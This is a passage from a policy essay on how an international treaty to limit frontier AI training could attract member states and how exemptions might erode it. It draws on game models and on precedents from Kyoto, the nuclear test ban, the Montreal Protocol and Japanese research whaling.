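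Scher and colleagues think that nobody, including regulators and international bodies, currently understands it well enough. But they do not permanently rule out a joint project. Their possible conditions for lifting the restrictions include years of success in solving such problems and a globally monitored development project that proceeds with due caution. They disagree with the consortium's supporters mainly about when the joint project should begin. An early start would give researchers powerful systems to study, but it would also create a set of weights that every member state had helped to pay for and might want to take home.

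## Why states would join: incentives and entry conditions

An agreement that limited frontier training would make countries outside it safer too, so a government could gain from it without joining, which economists call free riding. Negotiators of earlier treaties dealt with this by delaying entry into force until enough states had ratified, by cutting outsiders off from trade, and by paying poorer countries to join. Exemptions can also attract states by reducing what members must give up.

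### Ten states and one treaty

Suppose ten equal states can each restrain their AI developers. A state that does so loses 4 units of value, in growth or military advantage, and every state, including that one, gains 1 unit. If *k* states join a treaty and restrain their developers, each member gets *k* − 4 and each outsider gets *k*.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Total for all ten |
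|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 30 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | 36 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 42 |
| 10 | 6 | – | 60 |

The states' combined payoff is highest when all ten join. But a state that leaves avoids a burden of 4 and loses only the benefit of 1 from its own restraint, so it gains 3 if the others carry on. The gain is the same however many members there are. Each state therefore prefers to stay out, and if all ten do, each gets 0.

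A minimum participation rule changes states' incentives. Suppose the treaty lapses if it has fewer than six members. If exactly six states belong, each gets 2 by staying and 0 by leaving, so all six stay. The four outsiders get 6 each and have no reason to join. The rule therefore secures six members and no more, and every state would rather be one of the four outside.

The drafters could raise the minimum to ten. Each state would then get 6 by joining and 0 by refusing, but a single government that miscalculated or held out for a better deal would leave all ten with nothing. The minimum of six also has a weakness, because if the sixth state left, the other five could still get 1 each by continuing without it, compared with 0 if they stopped. A government might leave in the hope that they would continue, which would give it 5.

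Without a minimum, outsiders must have something else to lose by staying out. Joining six members lowers a state's payoff from 6 to 3, so it will join only if exclusion would lower its payoff by more than 3.

Real states are unequal, unlike the players in the game. A country with no advanced chips gives up almost nothing by joining an agreement to limit training and adds almost nothing to it, while the United States or China would give up a great deal. The game also assumes that everyone can see which states are restraining themselves. If one of ten members secretly went on training, it would get 9 instead of 6 and keep any other benefits of membership, so it would gain more by cheating than by leaving openly.

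A race for a decisive lead would change the payoffs most. If such a lead were worth an extra 20 to the only state still racing, that state would get 29 outside the treaty and 6 inside it, so a penalty of 3 would not persuade it to join. By contrast, a government that feared losing control of its own systems might put the cost of restraint below 1, and would then hold back even without a treaty. In a weakest-link problem, where safety depends on the least restrained state, six restrained states would provide no safety while the other four raced.

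### Who must ratify first

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 could take effect only after at least 55 parties to the climate convention had ratified it, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 (UN Treaty Collection, *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*). The United States accounted for 36% of those emissions and Russia for 17% (Sun Journal, 2004).

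President George W. Bush withdrew American support for the Kyoto Protocol in 2001. The remaining countries in the group had 64% of the emissions, but only 47% without Russia, so Russian ratification became vital, as UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact* explains. Like the sixth state in the game, Russia could now bargain. In May 2004 the European Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin said the same day that Russia would speed up ratification. The protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005.

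The rule did give Russia a reason to join. But the largest emitter in the group was still outside, and China, India, Brazil and Indonesia were parties without emission targets. A treaty can meet its entry condition and still leave out most of the activity it is supposed to reduce.

The nuclear test-ban treaty has a much stricter condition. It enters into force 180 days after all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty ctbt* (2026). The *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) from CTBTO, the organisation preparing to verify the ban, explains that the negotiators listed every country that had formally taken part in the last stage of the talks and had a nuclear power or research reactor. A reactor is a reasonable sign that a country might one day build a bomb, but requiring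 every listed state to ratify gave each of the 44 governments a veto over the treaty's entry into force.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty still lacks nine of the ratifications it needs to enter into force. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) names the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel, which have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have done neither. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, which Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) describes as a way of matching the American position. Tonga became the 179th party in July 2026, but its ratification is not one of those required.

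Signatories have nonetheless built most of the monitoring system. By June 2025 the CTBTO had installed 301 of 321 planned stations. Its budgets since 1997 came to the equivalent of about $3.1 billion, around 80% of it for verification. But on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force. Such a delay would do more harm to an AI agreement, because no instrument can detect a training run from another continent the way a seismometer can detect an underground explosion.

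Delay also gives states time to finish work that the treaty will forbid. China carried out its last nuclear test on 29 July 1996, six weeks before the General Assembly adopted the test ban. Developers would have even more reason to hurry if models that exist when the agreement begins remain legal, as Scher and colleagues propose.

The minimum participation needed for an AI treaty to enter into force could be measured in computing power instead of emissions. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States hosts 70% of the world's training compute, China 15% and all other countries 15%. With a threshold of 55%, the treaty could not enter into force without the United States, but it could without China. The threshold would have to exceed 85% to require both, and the remaining countries could then block the treaty if they all refused to join.

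Naming the two countries would be simpler. Each would gain a formal veto, but this would matter little because a training limit would achieve little if either stayed out. The test-ban treaty shows the risk of naming many more. Naming countries would also avoid the need to measure each country's share of compute. Kyoto's drafters could use official emission figures from 1990, but governments do not yet have to report their compute, and this year's shares might be badly out of date by the time the treaty was ready.

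### Trade limits and money in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 on substances that deplete the ozone layer also had a minimum: eleven ratifications, from parties that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption. When it took effect in 1989, it had 29 states and the European Community as members, with 82% of the consumption of CFCs, the main chemicals it controlled, according to Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*

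The protocol's drafters then put pressure on states to join by restricting trade with non-parties. Parties had to stop importing the controlled substances from non-parties in 1990. In 1993 they had to stop exporting the substances to non-parties, and they began to ban imports of products containing them, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-party could avoid these bans by showing that it was obeying the protocol's limits.

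Such exclusion hurts outsiders more as a treaty grows. In the ten-state game, suppose that each member's refusal to trade lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.5. With six members, the outsider loses 3, the same as it would lose by joining, so it has no clear reason to join. With seven, it loses 3.5 by staying out, so it joins, and the eighth member makes exclusion still worse for the other two. A minimum of seven members and a trade ban would therefore bring in all ten states, although neither would do so alone.

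Accounts of the protocol usually cite the example of South Korea, which first expanded its own production of CFCs, then joined in 1992 when its exporters faced losing foreign markets. Parties hardly needed to apply the trade bans, since nearly every country joined.

China and India were reluctant for a different reason. They wanted refrigerators for their growing populations and did not want to pay for replacing chemicals that had made other countries rich. In 1990 the parties created a fund of $160 million for the first three years, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Richer countries had paid more than $4 billion into the fund by the early 2020s.

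Such payments can benefit both sides. In the game, a seventh state's restraint gives the six members a total of 6, while joining lowers that state's own payoff by 3. If each member pays it 0.6, the newcomer receives 3.6 and gains 0.6 overall, and each member keeps 0.4. However, a state that would have joined without payment may hold out for money.

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) compared 211 global environmental treaties in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* Treaties that promised assistance to developing countries had 648% more ratifications than otherwise similar treaties, and the effect was stronger among the poorest countries. More specific obligations reduced ratifications, but monitoring and enforcement provisions had no significant effect.

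An increase of 648%, to about seven and a half times as many parties, is too large to credit to the money alone. Governments may be more likely to include assistance in treaties that they already expect every country to join, and Bernauer and colleagues admit that they cannot fully rule out this bias. They also suspect that much of the monitoring and enforcement in these treaties is only nominal, which would explain why it did not deter countries from joining. The study also counts every ratification equally, which limits its relevance to AI, because a fund might bring a hundred countries into an AI treaty without affecting any frontier training runs.

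The Montreal Protocol was also easier to join than an agreement on frontier AI would be, because restraint was cheap. Chemical companies were developing substitutes, and the American government expected the benefits of fewer skin cancers to far exceed the costs. Nobody has a substitute for frontier AI, and no fund could compensate the United States or China for giving up a lead that it believed would decide a war.

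### Clubs that charge outsiders

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a similar penalty in climate policy. Members of his "climate club" would adopt a common minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff was meant to make joining worthwhile, so it would not need to reflect the carbon in the goods.

Nordhaus modelled 15 regions, with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton and tariffs from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, no coalition that did much to cut emissions was stable. At $25 a ton, a tariff of a few per cent was enough for nearly every region to join. Higher carbon prices required higher tariffs, and at $100 some regions stayed out even with a 10% tariff. In the ten-state game, a stricter duty also requires a greater loss from exclusion.

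Governments have not tried his proposal in full. The climate club that the G7 countries announced in 2022 did not include tariffs on outsiders. A tariff hurts consumers in the country that imposes it, invites retaliation, and conflicts with the WTO rule against discriminating between trading partners. Members of an AI club could invoke the security exception in Article XXI, but WTO panels in 2022 did not accept that a global steel surplus was an emergency. An excluded country would argue that its AI laboratories were not an emergency either.

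### What an AI club could withhold

An AI treaty could deny outsiders access to computing power, which is more relevant to AI than the general market for goods. Scholefield and colleagues cite a description of computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Excludable means that suppliers can deny it to particular buyers. Safety from a runaway system is not excludable, since a country that refuses to join is just as safe as its neighbours. Making access to chips conditional on membership would add a benefit that can be withheld from countries that don't join.

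Scher and colleagues propose rewards and penalties. Members would get access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and possibly security benefits. Outsiders would face export controls on AI chips and the inputs for making them. The draft also provides for economic sanctions, visa bans and, if needed, action to disrupt dangerous development.

Chips are probably the best of these inducements. Only a few factories make them, they become outdated within several years, and a country needs them to run existing models as well as to train new ones, so exclusion would do a country more harm every year. Withholding chips also makes an outsider less able to do what the treaty forbids, whereas a tariff on its exports would only make it poorer.

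But exclusion encourages a country to build its own supply, as South Korea briefly did with CFCs. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, under rules that have changed several times, and China has responded by investing heavily in its own industry. The Tribune notes that the two governments still disagree about whether export controls are legitimate. Washington could ease them as part of its offer to Beijing, but only if inspectors could see how China used the chips, because otherwise the reward for joining would make cheating easier.

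Access to models is a weaker inducement. Anyone can already download capable models, so a state that stayed out would lose only the extra capability of the best models that members share. That advantage might grow if members stopped publishing weights, or shrink if a training limit kept the best models from improving.

Withholding safety research from non-members would be a poor way to get them to join. The economist Scott Barrett, whom Bernauer and colleagues cite, argues that excluding non-parties from a treaty's research gives them a reason to ratify. That makes sense for research into cheaper refrigerants, but if a non-member is training dangerous AI systems, members are safer when its engineers know the latest methods of controlling them. Members could withhold only the safety research that also makes models more capable, although they would often disagree about which research does.

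### Starting with two

The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would begin with the United States and China and expand to as many countries as possible. They estimate that a pact between the two without worldwide enforcement would hold only until the next country caught up, probably in a couple of years. They expect most other states to join because of the two countries' influence and growing concern about the danger, with sanctions as a last resort.

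A core of two can be more stable than a treaty among ten equals. Suppose that each power's restraint lowers its own payoff by 6 but raises both powers' payoffs by 4. If both hold back, each gets 8 − 6 = 2. If one leaves, the other would get 4 − 6 = −2 by continuing alone, so it will stop too, and both end up with 0. Neither can therefore leave and expect the other to carry on, as the sixth state could in the larger game. This stability depends on each power seeing what the other does, because one that cheated undetected would get 4 instead of 2.

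The core would then have to decide what to offer everyone else. Thompson and Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* describes the trade-off. A multilateral treaty offers the same deal to states with very different costs, so it gives some of them more than they needed to join. Bilateral deals can fit each state but take much more negotiating. A sensible combination would be one treaty for the common duties and separate agreements on chip supplies with the few countries that could otherwise build a frontier project.

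Two theoretical papers give some support to starting small. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* finds that a small initial coalition can grow, and that narrow, deep agreements last longer than broad, shallow ones. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that large groups of countries avoid deep commitments in their first trade agreement because they want different things, but that this problem should disappear in later agreements. Neither paper is about a race, in which an early bargain between the leaders might collapse before anyone else could join.

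### Exemptions as an inducement

An exemption reduces a state's loss from joining, whereas a penalty increases its loss from staying out. Suppose an exemption halves one state's duty in the ten-state game. The state then gives up 2, and its restraint gives every state, including itself, 0.5, so joining leaves it 1.5 worse off instead of 3. If losing access to chips would leave it 2 worse off, it stays out under the full duty but joins with the exemption.

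The effect of an exemption depends on which states use it. Suppose six of ten states have accepted the full duty, giving every state a benefit of 6 from restraint. If the other four join with half the duty, that benefit rises to 8. If the exemption is open to all ten states and they all use it, the benefit falls to 5, less than before the four joined.

The Montreal Protocol largely avoided this. It gave developing countries ten extra years to meet the limits, but only if they consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person. The United States could not claim the delay, and the countries that could were using little at the time. An AI treaty could give countries without large data centres more time to set up a licensing authority, and almost all frontier training would still be supervised in the meantime.

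Drafters should also be careful about what they get in return for an exemption. The negotiators of the Council of Europe's AI convention loosened the text for everyone and obtained an American signature, but the United States has not ratified the convention. By contrast, the extra $80 million in the ozone fund depended on China and India becoming parties. An AI treaty could similarly provide that a concession lapses if the state that asked for it does not ratify within three years.

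### Shallow treaties and the case for small ones

Political scientists disagree about whether a treaty has to become weaker as it attracts more members. They call a treaty's strictness its depth. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) measures depth by how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A treaty that banned training runs nobody was planning would have no depth, however severe its wording.

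Scholars such as Abram and Antonia Chayes have observed that states generally keep their treaties and that punishment has little to do with it. They attribute most violations to vague texts or weak administrations, and recommend advice and assistance as the remedy. Downs and colleagues reply that states choose which treaties to make. They compare these states to a school orchestra that loses three quarters of its rehearsals but makes no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier music. Similarly, high compliance may show that governments have promised little.

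Their numerical example is a trade agreement between two countries whose tariffs would otherwise be 100%. If one cheats, the other can punish it by raising its own tariff for a time. Only two periods of punishment are needed to deter cheating on a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty, and under their assumptions even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

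The same scholars later argued that a treaty should start with a few committed states. Gilligan illustrates the idea with eleven countries ranked from most to least willing to cut pollution. If all eleven join and decide by majority, they adopt the common level that the sixth country prefers. If only the five most willing join, they adopt the stricter level that the third prefers. The five can admit the other countries later, as those countries become more willing.

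### Gilligan's reply

Gilligan objects that this conclusion depends on giving all members the same duty. In his model, one state proposes a treaty with a separate limit for each member, and every invited state must accept it. A state loses from moving away from its preferred level of pollution and from any pollution by the others, and both losses grow with the square of the amount.

In one example, four states would each emit 1 unit without a treaty, and a fifth, more reluctant state would emit 2. The table compares a treaty among all five with one that excludes the fifth.

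| Emissions | No treaty | Four members | Five members |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that proposes the treaty | 1 | 0.465 | 0.514 |
| Each of the next three | 1 | 0.333 | 0.11 |
| Reluctant state | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| Total | 6 | 3.465 | 2.182 |

The reluctant state makes the smallest proportional cut, but including it lets the treaty require more of the others. They benefit so much from its cut from 2 to 1.34 that three of them will accept a limit of 0.11 instead of 0.333 in return. The earlier example with states A to E showed that exemptions can raise the total even when each state does only what it was already willing to do. Gilligan's result is stronger because the eager states become willing to do more.

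It also depends on the strong assumption that a single refusal prevents any treaty and sends every state back to bargaining. The reluctant state joins for this reason, even though it would lose less outside the four-member treaty (0.549) than inside the larger one (0.739). Gilligan acknowledges that this assumption sets free riding aside and that real treaties do not usually need every relevant state to join.

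### Which argument fits frontier AI

Gilligan's reply applies to many of the duties in an AI agreement. If Britain tests models, Japan pays for safety research and Kenya reports on its few data centres, each contribution helps even if they are unequal. Requiring identical duties would drive some of these countries away for no gain. His reply also applies to a training limit in the case of countries far from the frontier, which could accept lighter inspections than the United States.

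Gilligan's model does not fit the bargain between the two leaders, the United States and China, because in it the amount a state wants to pollute does not depend on what others do. Gilligan makes this assumption partly to keep the mathematics simple, and notes that with other preferences states might pollute more when others pollute less. Competitors in a race may well have such preferences, because the more one side holds back, the more the other can gain by pressing on. The United States, for example, would be very unlikely to accept a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP if China's limit were 10²⁵.

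The United States and China therefore need nearly the same limit, and identical duties bring back the trade-off between breadth and depth. Negotiators usually avoid it by leaving out the less willing state, but they can't do that here because both states are essential. The limit can be only as strict as the more reluctant state will accept, unless the other can offer something in return, such as chips.

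Downs and colleagues argue that deeper commitments need more severe penalties for cheating. A real training limit would be a very deep commitment, because the United States and China are both now doing what it would forbid. The obvious penalty, resuming the race, would endanger the country that imposed it. Gilligan observes that members of a pollution treaty who punish a cheat by polluting again also punish one another. Cutting off chips is safer because it affects only the violator, but it gives the United States much more power over China than China has over the United States. China would probably ask for protection against being cut off on a false accusation, such as a stock of chips in monitored storage on its own territory.

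### What middle powers want in return

If Washington and Beijing drafted an agreement alone, most other governments could only accept or reject the finished text. The Tribune's commentary from India warns that a dialogue about strategic stability could become an effort to set rules for everyone else. It asks for shared definitions, verifiable reporting and inclusive institutions, and urges India to help define an "incident" and a "capability threshold" before Washington and Beijing agree on the definitions between themselves.

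According to The Tribune, India has consistently argued that AI governance must not freeze the gap in capability between countries. A ban on new training above 10²⁴ FLOP would freeze that gap if it exempted existing models, because American and Chinese companies could keep systems that Indian companies would not be allowed to build. India has refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since the 1960s on similar grounds, because the treaty recognises five nuclear powers and forbids all other parties from acquiring nuclear weapons.

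Guaranteed access to the leaders' models would answer part of this complaint, as would a supply of chips for running them, at a known price and under a rule that suppliers could not cut off a member over an unrelated dispute. Without that rule, Washington would have a new way to pressure India if an Indian hospital system depended on American models, and joining the treaty might look riskier than staying out. A modest fund could pay for national inspectors and laboratories. These are smaller concessions than an exemption for training.

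Some middle powers also have something to offer. Dutch, Japanese, Taiwanese and South Korean companies make essential machines, materials or components for AI chips, so export controls on outsiders would fail without their cooperation. Taiwan makes the majority of the most advanced chips, but China would object to its signing as a state, so the drafters would need another way to bind its companies. India has less control over chip supply but can bargain with both the American and Chinese camps. It belongs to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains, and has stayed out of WAICO, the AI cooperation organisation that China launched.

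Voting rights will be the hardest demand to meet. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let its two-member council admit other states with significant power or specific leverage over AI development, but they want few decision-makers so that the parties can change the rules quickly. Speed is a good reason to let two governments control the threshold for training runs, which may need frequent changes, but a much weaker reason to let them alone decide which countries may buy chips, because every other member would depend on that decision and neither of the two would ever be refused chips.

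## How exemptions weaken commitments over time

When a state joins a treaty because of an exemption, the exemption stays in the text, and the parties may come to use it far more than the negotiators expected. A treaty erodes when it requires less in practice over time while its text stays the same. Suppose an AI treaty requires inspectors to attend every training run above a threshold, except runs for national defence. In the first year, developers carry out 100 runs above the threshold and governments exempt 5 of them. Five years later, there are 200 runs and 120 exemptions. Inspectors now attend 40% of the large runs instead of 95%, although no government has broken a rule and the text has not changed.

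Repeated exemptions weaken a commitment gradually, with no clear date on which it fails. The other parties could object at any point, but no single exemption would seem serious enough to ruin the treaty. By contrast, an open breach leaves the duty intact, so the other parties can still demand compliance. An amendment lowers the duty only after governments have negotiated the change, and a withdrawal ends it for one state on a known date.

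Whether more exempt activity weakens a commitment depends on both the share and the number of runs that are exempt. If the exempt runs had doubled from 5 to 10 and the total had also doubled, inspectors would still attend 95% of the runs. But if one accident anywhere could harm everyone, ten uninspected runs are worse than five, whatever the share.

### Five mechanisms

The simplest mechanism is relabelling, in which people change an activity, or only its description, until it fits the exemption. In the 1970s American fuel economy rules set looser standards for light trucks than for cars, since farmers and builders needed trucks. Carmakers then designed family vehicles that met the definition of a light truck. Chrysler's PT Cruiser looked like a small hatchback but counted as a truck because owners could remove the rear seats to make a flat cargo floor. Light trucks grew from about a fifth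 of new American vehicles in the mid-1970s to well over half. Similarly, an AI developer might need only a defence contract to relabel the training of a general model as exempt military work.

Governments also match their rivals' use of an exemption. When one party exempts a large training run, its competitors may fall behind unless they do the same, and the first party can hardly object if they do.

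Repeated use can then change what the exemption means in law. Article 31(3)(b) of the Vienna Convention requires treaty interpreters to consider later practice that "establishes the agreement of the parties" on a treaty's meaning. The UN Charter, for instance, requires the "concurring votes" of the Security Council's permanent members for decisions of substance. Read literally, this would let a permanent member block a decision by abstaining. For many years, however, the Council's members did not treat abstentions as vetoes, and in 1971 the International Court of Justice accepted that practice. If parties to an AI treaty spent a decade exempting commercial models that had a defence contract, a tribunal might likewise conclude that "defence research" included them. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, concluded in 2018 that silence may also count as acceptance when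 the circumstances call for a reaction. A party that disagrees with a rival's claim therefore has reason to object promptly, even if it expects no result.

Industries can come to depend on an exemption. In 1961 importing countries obtained a one-year arrangement that let them restrict cotton textile imports in ways trade rules normally forbade. They replaced it with a longer one, extended it to wool and synthetic fibres in 1974, and did not remove the last quotas until 2005. Textile firms in rich countries lobbied for each renewal, and some exporting countries also came to value their guaranteed share of the market. An exempt military data centre would similarly have staff, suppliers and a local member of parliament with reasons to defend the exemption.

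Finally, technical progress can widen an exemption even if its definitions stay the same. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban new training at 10²⁴ FLOP but let developers give models that predate the agreement up to 10²³ FLOP of further training. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, 10²³ FLOP would achieve as much after about two years as 10²⁴ FLOP could at the start. At a sixfold rate, this would take about 15 months. The comparison is rough, because better methods for initial training may help less with further training. An exemption can also widen if it refers to something outside the treaty that changes. The drug conventions, for example, refer to each country's basic legal concepts.

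### A cascade among ten parties

Matching can spread from one party to all the others or stop almost immediately, depending on very small differences between them. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) illustrates this with a crowd of 100 people who might riot. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must riot before that person joins in. If the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each, the person with threshold 0 starts rioting, the person with threshold 1 follows, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only one person would riot.

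Use of an exemption can spread through a treaty one party at a time. Suppose a treaty has ten parties, each with a threshold, the number of other parties that must use the exemption before it will. One party will use it even if nobody else does, another will use it once one party has, and so on up to a party that waits for the other nine. Each year, the exemption is used by every party whose threshold is no higher than the previous year's count. Starting from zero, the count rises by one each year until all ten parties use the exemption.

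If the second party's threshold is 2 instead of 1, one party uses the exemption in the first year and no others follow, because none has a threshold of 1. This change raises the average threshold only from 4.5 to 4.6.

| Year | Thresholds 0, 1, 2, 3 … 9 | Thresholds 0, 2, 2, 3 … 9 | The same, after one emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
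| 5 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

The last column shows that a single emergency can undo the good result. Suppose a war forces the most reluctant party, which has a threshold of 9, to use the exemption once. There are now two users, which is enough for the two parties with a threshold of 2 to start using it. Their use brings in the next two parties, and within five years all ten are using the exemption. When the war ends, the reluctant party keeps using it because the nine others are too.

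Granovetter warns against inferring people's dispositions from what a group ends up doing. If only one of ten parties had used the exemption after several years, a treaty secretariat might report that the parties were showing restraint, when one more emergency could lead them to abandon the treaty. The secretariat would learn more by finding out what each party would do if a second one used the exemption. The first two or three uses therefore deserve far more scrutiny than the eighth, by which time an objection would come too late. If the other parties publicly question the first user, or make it explain itself, they may raise the second party's threshold from 1 to 2, which in this example saves the treaty.

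Secrecy makes this harder because a government that cannot see what its rivals are doing will act on what it suspects. In the second column, if every party believed that there was one hidden user besides the visible one, the parties with a threshold of 2 would use the exemption too. This would start the cascade even if the hidden user did not exist.

The model probably exaggerates the danger in one respect, because it assumes that governments do not look ahead. A government that expects its own use of an exemption to lead nine others to follow may hold back, and a similar calculation helped limit the use of the trade agreement's security exception for decades. The model also counts all users equally, although the United States and China would respond mainly to each other. If each has a threshold of 1, a cascade between them takes only one step, because once either uses the exemption for any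 reason, the other does too.

### Research permits for whales

The 1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling contains an exemption that Japan came to use on a very large scale. Article VIII, quoted in the International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic*, lets a government permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", with whatever limits on number and other conditions the government "thinks fit". Whaling under such a permit is exempt from the rest of the convention. The article requires the whalers to process the carcasses as far as practicable, and they may sell the meat. According to WWF's *IWC 61 Whaling Facts/Figures*, Japan killed 840 whales under permits in the 31 years before the ban on commercial whaling, or about 27 a year.

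In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. Japan lodged an objection, which exempted it from the new limits, but withdrew it in 1986. Australia later told the International Court of Justice that Japan had withdrawn it under the threat of American trade sanctions. The moratorium bound Japan after the 1986–87 season, and Japan began a research whaling programme in the Antarctic the following season.

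The table adds up Japan's entries in the International Whaling Commission's *Total catches*, which lists each Antarctic season under the year it began.

| Year | Whales killed under research permits | Whales killed commercially |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 0 | 2,769 |
| 1988 | 241 | 0 |
| 1995 | 540 | 0 |
| 2000 | 532 | 0 |
| 2005 | 1,243 | 0 |
| 2010 | 445 | 0 |
| 2014 | 196 | 0 |
| 2018 | 640 | 0 |
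| 2020 | 0 | 307 |
| 2022 | 0 | 270 |

Japan killed about 17,600 whales under permits between 1987 and 2019. That is more than 500 a year, roughly twenty times the rate under permits before the moratorium.

Australia called this commercial whaling under the guise of science. It pointed to a Japanese official who said in 1983 that the aim was to ensure whaling could continue "in some form or another", and to a government study group that recommended scientific whaling in 1984 for the same reason. Japan replied that Australia had taken the statements out of context. The Commission had adopted the moratorium because it lacked data on whale stocks, so Japan thought it best to start collecting data quickly. Australia's account is more convincing because of the timing and the jump in numbers, though Japan's argument has some force, since the moratorium came with a promise of a comprehensive scientific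 assessment by 1990.

The moratorium still greatly reduced whaling. The Commission's totals for all whaling, including subsistence hunting by indigenous communities, fell from 6,727 whales in 1986 to 669 in 1988. Hakai Magazine reports these figures as commercial catches, but the Commission lists no commercial catches for 1988. More than half of the 669 whales were killed under research permits, but that was far fewer than the ban had spared.

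Other whaling countries also used the exemption: Iceland and South Korea in 1986, Japan in 1987 and Norway in 1988. Iceland exported most of its whale products to Japan, according to *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), a report by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. This sequence is weak evidence that one country's use of the exemption led others to follow, because each country had its own whalers to keep in work. The practice also spread no further. South Korea stopped after a year, and Norway returned to commercial whaling in 1993 under its objection to the moratorium, which still stood. Most of the other parties had no whaling fleet, so Japanese whaling would not have tempted them to use the exemption.

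### What the court decided, and what Japan did next

In 2005 Japan began a second Antarctic whaling programme. It aimed to kill about 850 minke whales a year, around twice the earlier number, along with 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. Australia sued in 2010, and the International Court of Justice ruled against Japan on 31 March 2014 by twelve votes to four.

The court held that a government has discretion over the conditions of a permit, but that whether the whaling is for research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". It asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims, without trying to define science or discover the officials' motives. The court therefore had to examine the programme in detail. Japan had planned to study how three species compete for food, but in seven seasons it had killed no humpbacks and only 18 fin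 whales, partly because its main ship could not haul large whales aboard. It had not adjusted its aims or targets accordingly. It had killed about 3,600 minke whales but could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from nine of the whales. The head of Japan's fisheries agency had also told a parliamentary committee that the programme was necessary for a stable supply of minke meat.

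Australia had asked the International Court of Justice to go further, arguing that the Commission's resolutions discouraging the killing of whales for research were an agreement on the meaning of Article VIII, or practice showing one. The court disagreed, because the Commission had adopted many of those resolutions without Japan's support, and the ones adopted by consensus did not limit killing to a last resort. Under the rule on later practice, a party that objects can usually stop a loose practice from becoming the accepted meaning, but the heaviest user of an exemption can also stop the others from agreeing on a narrow reading.

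After the ruling, Japan caught no whales in the Antarctic for one season, 2014–15. The court had stopped only one research whaling programme, and Japan designed another with a smaller target. The Institute of Cetacean Research, the Japanese body that ran the hunts, gives this target as 333 minke whales a year. By 2018 Japan was killing 640 whales a year under permits, more than three times the 2014 figure.

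In December 2018 Japan announced that it would leave the convention. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2018) said this was because some members cared only about protecting whales and had never properly reconsidered the moratorium. Iruka & Kujira Action Network (2018), a Japanese campaign group, thought the cost of research whaling was another reason. From July 2019 Japan hunted commercially in its own waters and no longer hunted in the Antarctic. The Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research, a Japanese policy institute, noted that leaving meant losing all the rights the treaty had given Japan, including the right to issue research permits. Japan has since killed about half as many whales a year as it did in 2018.

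When Japan left the whaling convention, it stopped hunting on the high seas, and its market for whale meat was shrinking. Its withdrawal was therefore better for whales than the exemption for scientific whaling had been. Withdrawal from an AI treaty is unlikely to have a similar benefit, because a state that left would probably do so to train larger models. A better guide for an AI treaty is the time it took to get a ruling on Japan's use of the exemption. The International Court of Justice ruled 27 years after Japan issued its first permits under the moratorium.

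### Critical uses of methyl bromide

Farmers use methyl bromide, a toxic gas, to kill soil pests before planting, and shippers use it to fumigate cargo. It also destroys ozone. The Montreal Protocol required developed countries to end production and consumption of the gas by 2005 and developing countries by 2015, but let the parties exempt uses they considered critical.

Users needed outside approval for a use to count as critical. In the United States, growers applied to the Environmental Protection Agency, the government chose which uses to nominate, and the parties to the protocol approved an amount. Each round took up to three years, according to EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*. Applicants had to show that they had no technically and economically feasible alternative and could not meet their needs from existing stocks. A technical committee with members from many countries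 reviewed every nomination. The parties approved a number of tonnes for each named use, normally for one year. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the protocol, lists a new decision for almost every year.

The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (2024), the protocol's expert body, records the amounts that the parties approved.

| Year | Developed countries (tonnes) | Developing countries (tonnes) |
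|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16,050 | – |
| 2007 | 9,161 | – |
| 2009 | 5,255 | – |
| 2011 | 2,343 | – |
| 2013 | 611 | – |
| 2015 | 412 | 333 |
| 2017 | 35 | 255 |
| 2019 | 34 | 82 |
| 2021 | 34 | 36 |
| 2023 | 34 | 19 |
| 2024 | 4 | 0 |

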